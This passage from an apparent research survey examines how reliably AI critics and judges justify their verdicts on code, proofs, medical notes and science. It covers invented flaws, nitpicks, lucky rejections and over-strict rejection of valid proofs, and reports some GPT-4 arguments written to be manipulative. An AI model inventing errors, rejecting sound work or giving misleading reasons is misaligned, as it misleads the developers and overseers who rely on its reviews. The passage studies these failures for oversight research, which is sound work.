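With gpt-oss-20B, the share of correct verdicts that the model had checked fell from 82% in the format with only the proposer's defence to 31% in the full debate. Its error rate also fell, from 18.1% to 16.9%, so scoring only the verdicts would have shown a slight improvement.

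A lucky rejection is not quite the same as a guess, though. For Qwen3-4B in the full debates, about 35% of the 988 answers were wrong, and the judge rejected about 57% of those and about 12% of the correct answers. The guessing correction from the previous section estimates that the judge detected roughly half of the wrong answers and that only about 10% of its correct rejections were guesses. In the transcript review, at least 30% of correct rejections were lucky.

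Both estimates can be right, because they measure different things. Qwen3-4B had access to the verdicts of a critic that rejected 63% of the wrong answers and only 16% of the correct ones. A judge that repeated those verdicts without checking them would do much better than chance, but the reviewer would still call the judge's correct rejections lucky.

A lucky rejection can still give the right reason. If the critic has named the real error and the judge copies it, the judge's ruling names it too. A judge may also trace a program carefully, in work the reviewer would have seen, but make a mistake and reject a wrong answer because of a fault that isn't there.

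The critics in this study did better than the weak judges. The reviewer found that the critics had worked through the problem themselves in 95% to 100% of their correct verdicts. These critics were larger models than the judges they addressed, and the review did not include the critic paired with Qwen3-4B. The percentages also don't show how many of the critics' stated reasons were right.

All of these rates come from Claude Opus's labels, which nobody compared with a person's, and one of the judges it reviewed belongs to its own model family. For the programming problems, the researchers first sampled about 20 questions from each kind of outcome for Qwen3.5-35B, and Claude Opus then reviewed the other two judges on the same questions. The range of 30% to 75% is therefore based on a few dozen rejections per format at most. The researchers put more weight on differences between judges than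 on the rates, since a reviewer that is too strict or too lenient with every judge would still show those differences. The drop from 82% to 31% is large enough to remain even with a good deal of this kind of error.

### Which figures can be compared

Two of the headline figures, 32% and 30.3%, are probably close only by coincidence, so their similarity is not good grounds for concluding that about a third of correct verdicts have bad reasons.

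| Study | Whose reasons | What counted as a bad reason | Who decided | Share of correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | one critic, on mathematics | missing the true error, or alleging an error in a correct solution | graduate students | 32% |
| Lu and colleagues | ten models, on security flaws | naming a different root cause, or none in particular | GPT-5, with human checks | 30.3% |
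| *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* | one weak judge, on programming | not doing the work to justify the verdict | Claude Opus, without human checks | 30% to 75% of rejections |

Lu and colleagues come closest to measuring rejections for the wrong reason, because whenever a model calls code vulnerable, they compare the cause it gives with a known one. The RealCritic figure would be comparable if it covered only rejections. The debate figure describes how the judge worked but doesn't show whether its reason was true, so it wouldn't be comparable even with a larger sample.

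Comparisons within a study are safer than comparisons across studies. Kamoi and colleagues read open and closed models' explanations of the same responses, and the debate researchers used the same questionnaire for all their judges. Both found that weaker models gave worse reasoning for their correct verdicts. Neither result gives a rate of faulty reasoning for today's best critics.

Two studies of the same models and answers could report different rates, because a reason can be partly right. In one of the debates, a program printed 4 when its input was 0, and the correct output was 1. The critic rejected the program and named that input, but claimed that the program would print 0. A strict grader could call this a false claim about the code, while a lenient one would say that the critic had found the failing case and that a programmer who ran the program on that input would have seen the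 bug at once. Studies can also differ in how they score a reason once someone has judged it. *Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (2025) derives both a lenient and a strict result from the same label, verdict and judgment of the model's rationale.

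## How many of the flaws that critics list are invented or trivial?

The claims in one critique can vary widely in quality, so a rating of the whole critique doesn't show how many are invented. The four critiques of the shop's price make ten claims in total, and only two of those claims name the real error in step 3.

| Kind of claim | Where it appears | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Names the real error | A; D on step 3 | 2 |
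| Invents an error | B on step 1; D on steps 1 and 2 | 3 |
| Objects to a consequence of the real error | D on steps 4, 5 and 6 | 3 |
| Nitpick | C on clarity | 1 |
| Too vague to check | C on rounding | 1 |

Claim precision, the share of claimed flaws that are real, averages 29% across the four critiques. Pooling all ten claims gives 20%, because D's long list then carries more weight. Error recall, the share of real errors that a critique names, is 50% by either method.

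Neither measure distinguishes among the eight claims that miss the real error.

### Rating critiques of known bugs

To count invented claims, researchers need to know what is actually wrong with the work. In a 2024 study at OpenAI, McAleese and colleagues therefore had people insert the bugs when they tested CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that they had trained to criticise code.

1. Contractors edited code written by ChatGPT to insert subtle bugs. They described each bug as if they had caught it in a code review.
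2. The contractors also ran an existing critic on the altered code and checked that it missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The researchers did not enforce this rule strictly, but it made the bugs noticeably harder to find.
3. Raters then compared four critiques of the same code without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. They had the description of the bug in front of them.
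4. They answered the rating form's questions about the known bug, nitpicks and invented bugs on a scale from 1 to 7. They also rated whether the critique missed any other severe problem and how good it was overall.

The researchers also used a second set of programs, with bugs that ChatGPT had made by itself and that an earlier rater had caught. These bugs were more natural, but less severe on average and easier to spot.

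Contractors working alone caught far fewer of the planted bugs than ChatGPT or CriticGPT, but their critiques contained the fewest nitpicks and invented bugs. Contractors working with CriticGPT had more, CriticGPT alone had more still, and ChatGPT had the most. McAleese and colleagues say CriticGPT's rate is still "quite high".

Raters nevertheless preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of comparisons on the natural bugs, although their instructions were to favour accurate critiques and avoid nitpicks. They apparently thought finding more real bugs was worth some false claims. The contractors who worked with CriticGPT started from its comments and often deleted some, but less often added their own. Their critiques were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's and contained fewer false claims.

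In one published example, a useful critique also contained weak claims. ChatGPT had to write a function that opens files only if they are inside a directory called "/safedir", and its code checked whether the file's path began with "/safedir". CriticGPT correctly objected that a directory with a similar name would pass the check. It also complained that the function opened files only for reading and that its error messages might reveal sensitive details. The researchers note that it overstated how serious these other issues were.

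Raters marked whether a critique had at least one invented bug, so the results give a rate per critique, not per claim. This penalizes longer critiques. If every claim independently had a 10% chance of being invented, 34% of critiques with four claims would contain an invented bug, and 52% of those with seven would. ChatGPT tended to write longer critiques than CriticGPT, which may explain part of its higher rate.

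Critique length probably also helps explain why models that invented more bugs caught more of the known ones. But better training can improve precision and recall at the same time. On the natural bugs, CriticGPT scored higher on both than a version of ChatGPT trained with a similar amount of data and computing power.

### Choosing how many flaws to report

McAleese and colleagues also built a search method that lets the user choose between longer and more cautious critiques. It relies on a reward model, a second model trained to predict the raters' overall rankings.

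1. The method forces the critic to begin by quoting a passage of the code, and samples four possible continuations.
2. The reward model scores the four, and the method keeps the best two.
3. It removes the ending of each and forces the critic to quote another passage, again sampling four continuations.
4. After four rounds it has 28 candidates, four from the first round and eight from each of the others.

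It then picks the candidate with the highest total:

total = reward-model score + length modifier × number of highlighted passages

In a hypothetical example, a program has four real bugs, and the search has produced three critiques that make one claim per highlighted passage.

| Critique | Claims | Claim precision | Error recall | Total, modifier 0 | Total, modifier 0.2 | Total, modifier 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
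| Short | 2 | 100% | 50% | **1.0** | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Medium | 4 | 75% | 75% | 0.7 | **1.5** | 2.3 |
| Long | 6 | 67% | 100% | 0.1 | 1.3 | **2.5** |

With no modifier, the short critique wins. All of its claims are real, but it misses two of the four bugs. With a modifier of 0.4, the long critique wins, so the user is shown all four bugs along with two false claims. The modifier adds the same bonus for a false claim as for a real one, so only the reward model's score discourages padding.

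The researchers tried four modifier values, which gave CriticGPT an average of two, three, four (the default) or five highlighted passages. Higher settings made the critiques more comprehensive but added spurious claims. The same search also made ChatGPT's critiques more comprehensive, but did not give them high precision.

CriticGPT without the search was more cautious, and it could be less comprehensive than ChatGPT on the natural bugs. The researchers did not know which setting would be best for training chat models. Finding out would have required a separate set of human ratings for each setting, which was too expensive.

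### Newer counts

Several benchmarks have since compared a critic's individual claims with a list of known errors, which gives precision and recall directly.

DeltaBench, the benchmark by He and colleagues, contains 1,236 long pieces of reasoning from models such as DeepSeek-R1, each divided into about 16 sections. Annotators with master's degrees or doctorates marked the sections that contained errors, and critics had to list all of those sections. GPT-4-turbo did best, with 57% recall and 37% precision. GPT-4o had 37% recall and 32% precision, and DeepSeek-R1 had 29% recall and 33% precision. The critic that found the most errors was also the most precise, unlike in the CriticGPT study, where catching more bugs came with inventing more of them.

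These scores depend on which sections a critic flags, not on its reasons, so the share of GPT-4-turbo's claims that are fully correct may be lower than 37%.

*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) sets a harder task with a benchmark called SPOT, which contains 83 recent scientific papers with 91 errors that the papers' authors had acknowledged. Of these errors, 32 led to a retraction. The critic must read the whole paper and list every error with its location. A claim counts only if its location matches that of an acknowledged error and GPT-4.1 confirms that it describes the same error. The best critic, OpenAI's o3, had a precision of 6.1% and a recall of 21.1%.

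These figures imply that o3 made a little under four claims per paper, and about one claim in 16 matched a listed error. Most of the papers had only one listed error, so even if o3 had found all 91 errors with the same number of claims, its precision would have been about 29%.

Code-review benchmarks also report how many false comments a developer would have to read. *SWR-Bench* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,000 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a software project. Human reviewers had asked for substantive changes to half of them. In the other 500, labeled "clean", the researchers found no requested changes and no sign that a later commit had fixed something the reviewers missed. Any comment on a clean pull request counted as false.

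| Review tool | Model | Claim precision | Error recall | False comments per pull request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PR-Review | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.7% | 23.2% | 1.1 |
| PR-Review | DeepSeek-R1 | 14.6% | 25.5% | 1.4 |
| Hybrid-Review | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.3% | 28.4% | 7.6 |
| Hybrid-Review | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.2% | 11.2% | 4.5 |

PR-Review uses a structured prompt, while Hybrid-Review gives the model extra reports from programs that scan code for suspicious patterns. With DeepSeek-R1, switching from PR-Review to Hybrid-Review raised recall by only three percentage points and produced over five times as many false comments. With Claude, Hybrid-Review produced many more comments than PR-Review but found less than half as many of the requested changes. A longer list of claims doesn't always include more real errors, though it would if the claims were random guesses.

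A second review doesn't always help either. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) tested several ways of having a model review 30 pieces of work with about five known errors each. Depending on the method, reviews averaged 3.1 to 4.4 false findings, and precision was 21% to 32%. In one comparison, adding a second review pass left the number of findings almost unchanged, but precision fell from 26% to 21% and recall from 28% to 23%.

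Ranking critics by comparing precision across these benchmarks would be misleading, because a claim is more likely to match something on a list of five errors than on a list of one, and on a clean pull request it can't match anything. The critics are also no longer among the best available, so these percentages are better evidence about how to measure false claims than about how many false claims current models make.

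### Inventing flaws in correct code

Any claim that a correct program fails to do its task is false, so invented flaws of this kind can be identified without a list of known errors. Jin and Chen (2026) used this approach in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* They gave five models a correct and a buggy solution to each of more than 700 programming tasks and asked whether the code met the written requirement. The models could not run the code. One prompt asked only for a verdict, a second also asked for an explanation, and a third asked for an explanation and a corrected program.

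The table shows how often the models rejected correct solutions to the tasks from MBPP, a collection of short Python problems.

| Critic | Verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.9% | 74.1% | 87.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58.5% | 55.7% | 62.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 34.7% | 35.1% | 39.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.7% | 91.9% | 88.2% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 60.9% | 47.8% | 74.3% |

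All five models rejected more correct code when they also had to supply a fix than when they gave only a verdict. Asking for an explanation but no fix more than doubled GPT-4o's false alarms but reduced Mistral's. Some of the rejections may have occurred because a short task description can have more than one reasonable interpretation.

Jin and Chen then sorted 4,190 rejections of correct code by the main reason the model gave. In 48.2% of them, the model claimed that the program's logic was wrong, often without giving an input that would make it fail. In another 14.1%, it relied on a requirement that was not in the task. Supposed errors at the boundary of a range, such as using "less than" instead of "at most", made up 13.2%, and misreadings of the task made up 11.7%. Complaints about speed, style or rounding were rare.

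The researchers also tried to catch these invented flaws by running the original program and the model's "fixed" version on the same tests. If both pass and behave alike, the fix was unnecessary, and the method overturns the rejection. On HumanEval, another of the study's task collections, this cut the average share of correct programs rejected from 55% to 16%. But part of that improvement comes from using HumanEval's own tests, which the correct programs already pass, so a developer without a good set of tests would gain less.

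### Why nitpicks need a separate count

Nitpicks were rare in Jin and Chen's study, but that doesn't mean critics rarely make them in general. The models had to judge whether a program did what its task required. A complaint about style is a poor reason to say it didn't, so a model rejecting the code had to allege something serious.

Reviewers of pull requests have more freedom in what they comment on. Zeng and colleagues had a model classify each comment by whether it concerned the software's behaviour or its upkeep, such as naming, documentation and structure. With a simple prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro made about 2.5 comments per pull request, and only about one in seven concerned behaviour. Its precision was 23% for comments about behaviour, compared with 8% overall. Comments about upkeep aren't all trivial, since bad structure can cause trouble later, but they make up most of the total, so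 the overall figure is a poor measure of how often the model invents bugs.

An invented bug can mislead a developer, while a nitpick mostly takes up time. A hospital checking its dosing software might accept many nitpicks to find one more real bug, but would worry more about invented bugs that prompt unnecessary changes. A team whose developers have begun to ignore review comments might care most about nitpicks. Neither could judge from a single precision figure of 20% whether a critic suits its needs.

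Invented and trivial flaws need different remedies. An instruction to report only serious problems should remove many nitpicks, but it won't stop a critic that misreads the code from reporting bugs that aren't there, and it might encourage the critic to exaggerate. Running a test can show that a reported bug doesn't exist, but it can't settle whether a variable has a bad name.

Nitpicks are also harder to count reliably, because raters must judge whether a bug is too minor to mention, while whether it exists is usually a question of fact. The contractors in McAleese and colleagues' study agreed more often about whether a critique had named the known bug than about whether it contained a nitpick. A published nitpick rate should therefore come with the raters' instructions and a measure of how often they agreed.

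### When a claim isn't on the list

Most of the precision figures above count a claim as false if it doesn't match a listed error. But the people who made the list may have missed an error, or left it out because it was minor. In SPOT, for example, experts read the claims that o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made about two withdrawn papers, one in mathematics and one in materials science. Gemini noticed that the materials science paper gave a surface area in square centimetres per gram when the unit should almost certainly have been square metres. The mistake, probably a typo, was not on the list, so the benchmark counted the claim as false.

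The experts found that other unlisted claims were wrong. In the mathematics paper, o3 alleged an error in a correct calculation. The actual gap was in the proofs of two theorems elsewhere in the paper. In the materials paper, o3 reported a contradiction between two concentrations of an acid, but one was for the acid before mixing and the other was for the final mixture.

Son and colleagues conclude that real errors outside their list are very unlikely, and treat the list as complete. Two papers are thin support for that assumption, and the result depends on it heavily. If p is the share of claims that match the list, and v is the share of unmatched claims that are nevertheless real, then:

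actual claim precision = p + (1 − p) × v

For o3, 6.1% of claims match the list of known errors. If 10% of its unmatched claims were also real, its precision would be about 15%, and if 25% were, it would be about 30%. When few claims match the list, even a small number of overlooked errors can change the precision greatly. Experts can estimate the share of unmatched claims that are real by checking a random sample, which takes much less work than checking all of them.

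*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) inserts errors into papers and reports only recall, the share of those errors that a review system finds. It doesn't measure how many claimed flaws are invented. A comment about an unaltered passage could identify a real flaw that was already there or invent one, and the paper argues that only expert annotators can tell which. Reporting only recall is reasonable if no experts are available, but it rewards systems for listing more flaws.

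A claim can also fail to match because the grader is too strict or compares the wrong things. One buggy program in Jin and Chen's study was supposed to count the digits of a number, but its loop stopped when the remaining number was 12 instead of continuing to 0. The critic identified this error but classified it as missing logic, while the benchmark classified it as a wrong value. The grader marked the bug type as a mismatch, although a programmer could have fixed the program from the critic's explanation.

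Comparing wording is worse still. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026) notes that measures of text similarity undercount valid review comments. In Zeng and colleagues' tests, an older tool, Code-Reviewer, scored far higher on one such measure, BLEU, than any tool built on newer models, yet only 4% of its comments matched a requested change. Asking a language model whether two comments describe the same issue works better, though it can't make up for an incomplete list of issues. In Zeng and colleagues' test of this method on 100 reviews, the models agreed with human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with each other.

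The alternative is to check each claim against the work itself. *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Analyze Multiple Dimensions of Code Review* (2025) had people judge whether each comment matched the issue in the original human review and whether the issue it described existed in the code. A comment that passes only the second test describes a real issue that the original reviewer didn't report.

*HalluJudge* (2026) automates part of this work. A language model reads a code change and a review comment, without any list of known issues, and decides whether the comment is hallucinated. The researchers compared its decisions with human labels and with which comments developers had marked with a thumbs-up. The human labels are the better test, because a developer in a hurry may approve a convincing comment about a bug that isn't there, or ignore a correct one that seems too minor to fix.

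## How far do scores fall when the critic must name the real error?

To measure how much credit a critic would lose if a benchmark also checked its reasons, researchers have to score the same critiques twice, once on the verdict alone and once on the errors they name. Counts of false claims don't show this loss. Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) scored critiques from 11 models both ways with VerifierBench, part of *AdvancedMathBench*. VerifierBench contains 888 proofs that language models wrote for university-level problems, up to the level of doctoral qualifying exams.

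The proofs are harder to judge than a random sample, because the researchers had a small model judge each candidate proof several times and kept plausible proofs on which its verdicts varied. Experts with doctoral-level training then marked fatal errors, which break the overall argument, and recoverable errors, which are local slips that a small correction would fix. Some earlier benchmarks recorded only the first error in a solution, but model-written proofs often contain a trivial slip before the fatal error.

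One proof in the set is meant to show that the circle has the shortest perimeter of all closed curves enclosing a given area. It shows that a shortest curve would have to be a circle, and step 9 concludes that the circle is the shortest. The experts marked step 9 as fatal because the proof never establishes that a shortest curve exists. They marked step 5 as recoverable because it mixes up two sign conventions.

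### Four grades for a verdict and its reasons

1. The critic receives the problem and the proof, but no reference solution. It writes an assessment and lists the errors it finds.
2. A second model, gpt-oss-120b, compares this list with the experts' notes. This is meta-verification, a second check of whether the flaws a critic reports exist and justify its verdict.
3. A claim matches the notes only if it points to the same step, gives materially the same reason, and has support in the text of the proof.
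4. The second model gives the whole critique one of four grades.

The last column of this table applies the grades to invented critiques of the curve proof.

| Grade | Credit | What the critique does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 1 | finds the first fatal error and every recoverable error before it, with no significant false claims | names the gap in step 9 and the slip in step 5 |
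| Basic match | 0.75 | finds the first fatal error, but misses recoverable errors or adds a few minor false claims | names only the gap in step 9 |
| Poor match | 0.5 | rejects the proof but misses the first fatal error, or makes many or serious false claims | names only the slip in step 5, or invents a fault elsewhere |
| Wrong polarity | 0 | reaches the wrong verdict | finds nothing wrong |

Verdict-only scoring would give full credit to every critique in the table except the last. The next table gives both scores for six of the models. Balanced F1 is the harmonic mean of the scores on valid and invalid proofs.

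| Critic | Invalid proofs, verdict only | Invalid proofs, graded | Fall | Balanced F1, verdict only | Balanced F1, graded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5-xhigh | 73.3 | 55.1 | 18.2 | 76.0 | 64.9 |
| GPT-5.5-high | 73.8 | 53.6 | 20.2 | 76.0 | 63.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70.6 | 55.8 | 14.8 | 74.1 | 65.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 66.9 | 51.5 | 15.4 | 73.9 | 63.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 49.0 | 39.1 | 9.9 | 64.4 | 55.2 |
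| Claude Opus 4.8 | 37.9 | 35.0 | 2.9 | 54.4 | 51.0 |

Across all 11 models, the score on invalid proofs fell by 12.3 points on average, and Balanced F1 fell by 9.0. A model that rejects more proofs can lose more points, so the falls are easier to compare as shares of the original score. Every model except Claude Opus 4.8 lost between 17% and 27% of its score on invalid proofs.

GPT-5.5-xhigh led DeepSeek-V4-Pro by 1.9 points of Balanced F1 when only verdicts were scored, and trailed it by 0.2 points when reasons counted too. That 0.2-point gap is too small to show that DeepSeek is the better critic, but GPT-5.5's lead depended on credit for rejections with incomplete or wrong reasons. All 11 models were available by late July 2026, so the scores don't cover models released since September.

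Claude Opus 4.8's small fall probably doesn't mean that its reasons were unusually good. On valid proofs a critique can get only full credit or none, so the two scores should agree there. They differ by at most 0.2 points for the other models, but Claude's score dropped from 96.4 to 93.8 under the graded scoring. In that scoring, the second model infers the verdict mainly from whether the critic lists any substantive errors. If Claude sometimes accepted a proof but listed a problem with it, the graded scoring would count that as a rejection. On an invalid proof, this would earn credit that the verdict-only score doesn't include, which would hide part of the fall.

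Grading mistakes by gpt-oss-120b can't explain most of the average fall. It agreed with the experts' grading 96.7% of the time. Even if all the disagreements concerned invalid proofs, which make up roughly half the set, only about 7% of invalid proofs would have a disputed grade. Moving a correct rejection from one grade to another changes its credit by at most 0.5, so the disputes could account for about 3.5 of the 12.3 points.

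### What half credit hides

It would be easy to read GPT-5.5-xhigh's fall of 18.2 points as the share of invalid proofs it rejected for the wrong reason. But a correct rejection with a bad reason still gets half credit, and one with a good but incomplete reason also loses some. Let E, B and P be the percentages of invalid proofs on which a critic gets an exact, basic or poor match. Then:

verdict-only score = E + B + P

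graded score = E + 0.75B + 0.5P

fall = 0.25B + 0.5P

Very different values of B and P can produce the same fall. Each row below gives GPT-5.5-xhigh's two published scores, 73.3 and 55.1.

| Possible mix | Exact | Basic | Poor | Accepted by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No poor matches | 0.5% | 72.8% | 0% | 26.7% |
| Some poor matches | 18.7% | 36.4% | 18.2% | 26.7% |
| As many as possible | 36.9% | 0% | 36.4% | 26.7% |

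In the top row, the critic finds the first fatal error in nearly every proof it rejects, but its critiques are seldom complete. In the bottom row, half of its correct rejections are poorly justified. Neither extreme is likely, but the published scores don't show where the critic falls between them.

In general, P is at most 2 × (fall) and at least 4 × (fall) − (verdict-only score). That lower limit is zero for most models, but GPT-5.5-high's fall was so large that between 7.0% and 40.4% of invalid proofs must have received a poor match from it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's range is 0% to 29.6%, which overlaps with GPT-5.5-xhigh's, so we can't tell from the scores which of those two more often rejects a proof on poor grounds.

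Kong and colleagues could settle most of this by publishing the number of invalid proofs at each grade for each critic. They would also need to separate the critiques graded as poor matches by cause. Some miss the first fatal error, but others may name it and get a lower grade for adding many false claims. A critique can also miss the first fatal error but correctly identify a later one, which is a better reason to reject the proof than an invented flaw.

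Half credit can also give a high score to a critic that solves each problem and then invents the error. If all its verdicts were correct but it named no real errors, it would score 1 on valid proofs and 0.5 on invalid ones. Its Balanced F1 would be 66.7, higher than the graded score of any model in the study.

### When a small complaint counts as a hit

Critics lost credit on valid proofs too. Kong and colleagues examined 95 valid proofs that GPT-5.5-xhigh had rejected. In 94 cases, it had penalized something that didn't matter, such as an omitted routine step, an equivalent way of writing a boundary, or a harmless choice of notation. In their example, the critic rejects a stability proof that uses a standard linear approximation because the proof doesn't repeat the familiar derivation.

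Intern-S2-Preview-35B, a much weaker critic, rejected only 17 valid proofs but accepted 251 invalid ones, while GPT-5.5-xhigh accepted 112 invalid ones. On 91 proofs of doctoral-level problems, GPT-5.5-xhigh accepted just 53% of the valid ones. Across the 11 models, those that wrote better proofs for the same problems tended to reject more invalid proofs (rank correlation 0.78) and accept fewer valid ones (correlation −0.49).

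The instructions may have encouraged this strictness. They told critics to treat a claim as correct only if the proof adequately justified it, and to judge conservatively when a step was plausible but unsupported. A critic that follows these instructions closely will object to many omissions that a mathematician would let pass.

VerifierBench also rewards some small complaints. It labels a proof incorrect if the experts marked any error, even a recoverable one, though under its annotation guide recoverable errors don't necessarily invalidate a proof. A critic gets no credit for accepting such a proof, but full credit for rejecting it and naming every slip, including some that researchers in this field would elsewhere call nitpicks.

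Recoverable errors are hard to tell apart from over-strict objections, because the guide's examples of recoverable errors include small omitted justifications, while its definition of over-strictness covers omitted conventional steps. The same objection to a missing line is therefore a hit if the expert marked the omission and a false alarm if the expert thought it routine. A critic that objects to every small omission will get some hits and some false alarms. Reporting scores on proofs with a fatal error separately from scores on proofs with only recoverable errors would show how much GPT-5.5-xhigh gains from such objections.

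### Separate scores for verdict, step and reason

Some studies record a critic's reasons without checking them. In *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026), a model that audits proofs gives the first defective step and a short reason for each rejection. The paper sorts these reasons into classes but cautions that the classes describe the auditor's claims, not independently confirmed errors.

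*MR-GSM8K* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2023), an older benchmark, provides the counts that VerifierBench lacks. Annotators checked about 3,000 step-by-step solutions that a small model had written for school mathematics problems. They recorded whether the reasoning was sound and, if it wasn't, identified the first wrong step and explained the mistake. A critic had to do the same. Graders checked its explanation only if it had rejected the solution and named the right step.

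The last three columns of the table are shares of all wrong solutions, so they show the loss at each stage. These models are now outdated, so the numbers are useful mainly for comparing the stages.

| Critic | Accepts correct solutions | Rejects wrong solutions | Also names the first wrong step | Also gives the right reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 69.5% | 91.8% | 48.8% | 46.3% |
| Llama 3 70B | 67.6% | 83.0% | 38.9% | 32.7% |
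| Claude 3 Sonnet | 35.1% | 89.8% | 25.2% | 19.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16.3% | 93.8% | 30.6% | 20.3% |
| Phi-3 3.8B | 11.3% | 98.5% | 32.9% | 18.0% |

GPT-4 Turbo named the right step and reason in only half of its correct rejections. Claude 3 Sonnet did so in 22% of its correct rejections, and Phi-3 in 18%. Verdict-only scoring on wrong solutions would have ranked Phi-3 first in this table, although it came last at explaining what was wrong.

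The guessing correction would not have revealed this. It estimates that GPT-4 Turbo detected 88% of the wrong solutions and Phi-3 detected 87%, although the Phi-3 estimate is unreliable because that model rejected nearly everything.

GPT-4 Turbo's score fell mostly because it failed to identify the step containing the error. When it found the right step, it nearly always gave the right reason too. Phi-3 gave the right reason for only 55% of the steps it correctly identified, so checking only the step would have inflated the weaker model's score far more.

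In one of the paper's examples, Claude 3 Sonnet found the faulty step but misunderstood the mistake. Someone invites 16 friends to a party and needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest because a quarter of them won't come. Each bag costs $2. The solution correctly works out 12 bags but then adds 0.25, giving 12.25 bags and a cost of $24.50. Claude objected to the addition and claimed the solution should have subtracted 0.25 from the 16 guests before multiplying. That would give about 11.8 bags and a cost of $23.63, but the right answer is $24.

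The drop in scores when critics must name the faulty step comes partly from strict marking. A critic that describes the real mistake but gives the number of the next step, where the effect appears, gets no credit for either the step or the reason. The marking of reasons, however, was sometimes too lenient. In one comparison, GPT-4 named the right step in 823 solutions. Human graders accepted its reason in 677 of them, while GPT-4 Turbo, acting as grader, accepted 732. For Claude 2, human graders accepted 185 reasons and GPT-4 Turbo accepted 224.

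Zeng, Chen and colleagues combine the three stages into one number, the MR-Score. Weights of 0.2 for the verdict, 0.3 for the step and 0.5 for the reason reproduce their published scores. With these weights, the critic with perfect verdicts and invented faults would get 20 out of 100, compared with 66.7 on VerifierBench. GPT-4 Turbo scored 50.5. By early 2025, the open model Qwen2.5-32B had reached 55.6, according to *Towards Reasoning Ability of Small Language Models* (2025).

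### Finding the wrong sentence in a medical note

Scores can fall much less when the critic must also locate the error. *MEDEC* (Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues, 2024) tested models on clinical notes. People with medical training had inserted an error, such as a wrong diagnosis or treatment, into about half of the notes. The critic had to decide whether a note contained an error, identify the sentence containing it, and correct that sentence. It could name only one sentence, so it couldn't submit a long list of claims.

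The shares below come from combining the paper's results for each type of error with its overall accuracy on the 925 test notes.

| Critic | Clears correct notes | Flags notes with an error | Also picks the right sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 38.2% | 95.2% | 83.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.2% | 62.5% | 53.7% |

When o1-preview flagged a note that did contain an error, it chose the wrong sentence only 12% of the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so 14% of the time. False alarms were a bigger problem for o1-preview, which flagged 62% of the correct notes. One likely reason the models rarely chose the wrong sentence is that the inserted errors are all of a few known types and a short note has few sentences that state a diagnosis or a treatment, so a critic that suspects an error has a good chance of picking the right sentence.

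The overall accuracy figures make the loss look even smaller. o1-preview's overall accuracy falls 6 points, from 67.5% for the verdict to 61.4% for finding the sentence with the error, but it falls 12 points on notes that contain an error. The overall figures also include correct notes, which score the same at both stages because they have no error to find.

Two doctors did the same task on part of the test set. On notes from real hospital records, one doctor's accuracy fell from 76% for the verdict to 42% for finding the erroneous sentence, a larger drop than either model had. The other doctor's fell only from 77% to 71%. Each error inserted in these notes had to contradict at least two other parts of the text. A reader who notices the contradiction may blame a different sentence from the one the annotator changed, so some of the drop may come from disagreement about which sentence is wrong.

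In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly judged that a medical note contained an error but picked the wrong sentence to correct. The note, about a young man who collapsed during a baseball game, gives the diagnosis as aortic stenosis, a narrowed heart valve. It should be hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a disease of the heart muscle. The note also records that the doctor heard no heart murmur. Claude noticed that aortic stenosis normally causes a murmur, but it then rewrote the finding to report one, changing the evidence to fit the wrong diagnosis.

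Scores for the rewritten sentences aren't comparable with those for the earlier stages, because they measure similarity to a reference text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most accurate model at giving verdicts and finding the sentence with the error, but it had the lowest similarity score, partly because it wrote long explanations. Similarity measures can also fail to recognize synonyms. One reference correction used the name Bruton agammaglobulinemia, and several models gave the equally correct X-linked agammaglobulinemia. *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical tests for language models, includes all three of the benchmark's tasks.

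### Where experts disagree about the error

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) assembled *FindTheFlaws*, a set of solutions with annotated errors in several fields, so that researchers could check whether critics find the actual flaw. Their 2026 conference paper tests eight models, of which o3 and Claude Opus 4 are the strongest. A Claude Sonnet model decided whether the critic had described the same error as the expert. The table gives the best model's result on each task.

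| Material | Verdict (F1) | Names the error | Comparison for naming the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exam answers | 0.94 | 80% | one clinician: 34% |
| Graduate-level science | 0.80 | 69% | o3 with the correct solution: 79% |
| University mathematics and science | 0.87 | 87% | o3 with the correct solution: 91% |
| Arguments about programs | 0.97 | 77% | human programmers: 60% |
| Sentences about surgery | 0.94 | 82% | three clinicians, by majority: 85% |

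Subtracting one column from another would be misleading. F1 here treats "correct" as the positive class and depends on both correct and flawed solutions, while the share of errors named is measured only on flawed ones. The best model may also differ between columns. But the paper reports a clear difference on the graduate-level science set, where GPT-4o's verdicts were about as good as those of Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini, but it was worse at identifying the errors.

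On the science questions, the best critic reached 69% without seeing the correct solution. Some of the missing 31 points probably reflect doubt about which error comes first, rather than mistakes by the critic. Experts had tried to write solutions that would fool a non-specialist and had one clear first error. Yet o3 agreed with the expert about the first error only 79% of the time, even when the researchers showed it both the correct solution and the flawed one.

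The programming material directly tests the reasons behind right verdicts. GPT-4 had written one argument for and one against each of 648 programs, and two programmers reviewed every argument. They found problems in 323 of the 648 arguments that reached the right verdict. Many of the prompts told GPT-4 which side to take, and a few asked it to argue as a manipulative programmer might, so the figure doesn't show how often it would reason badly without such instructions. The total also includes arguments that a correct program is correct.

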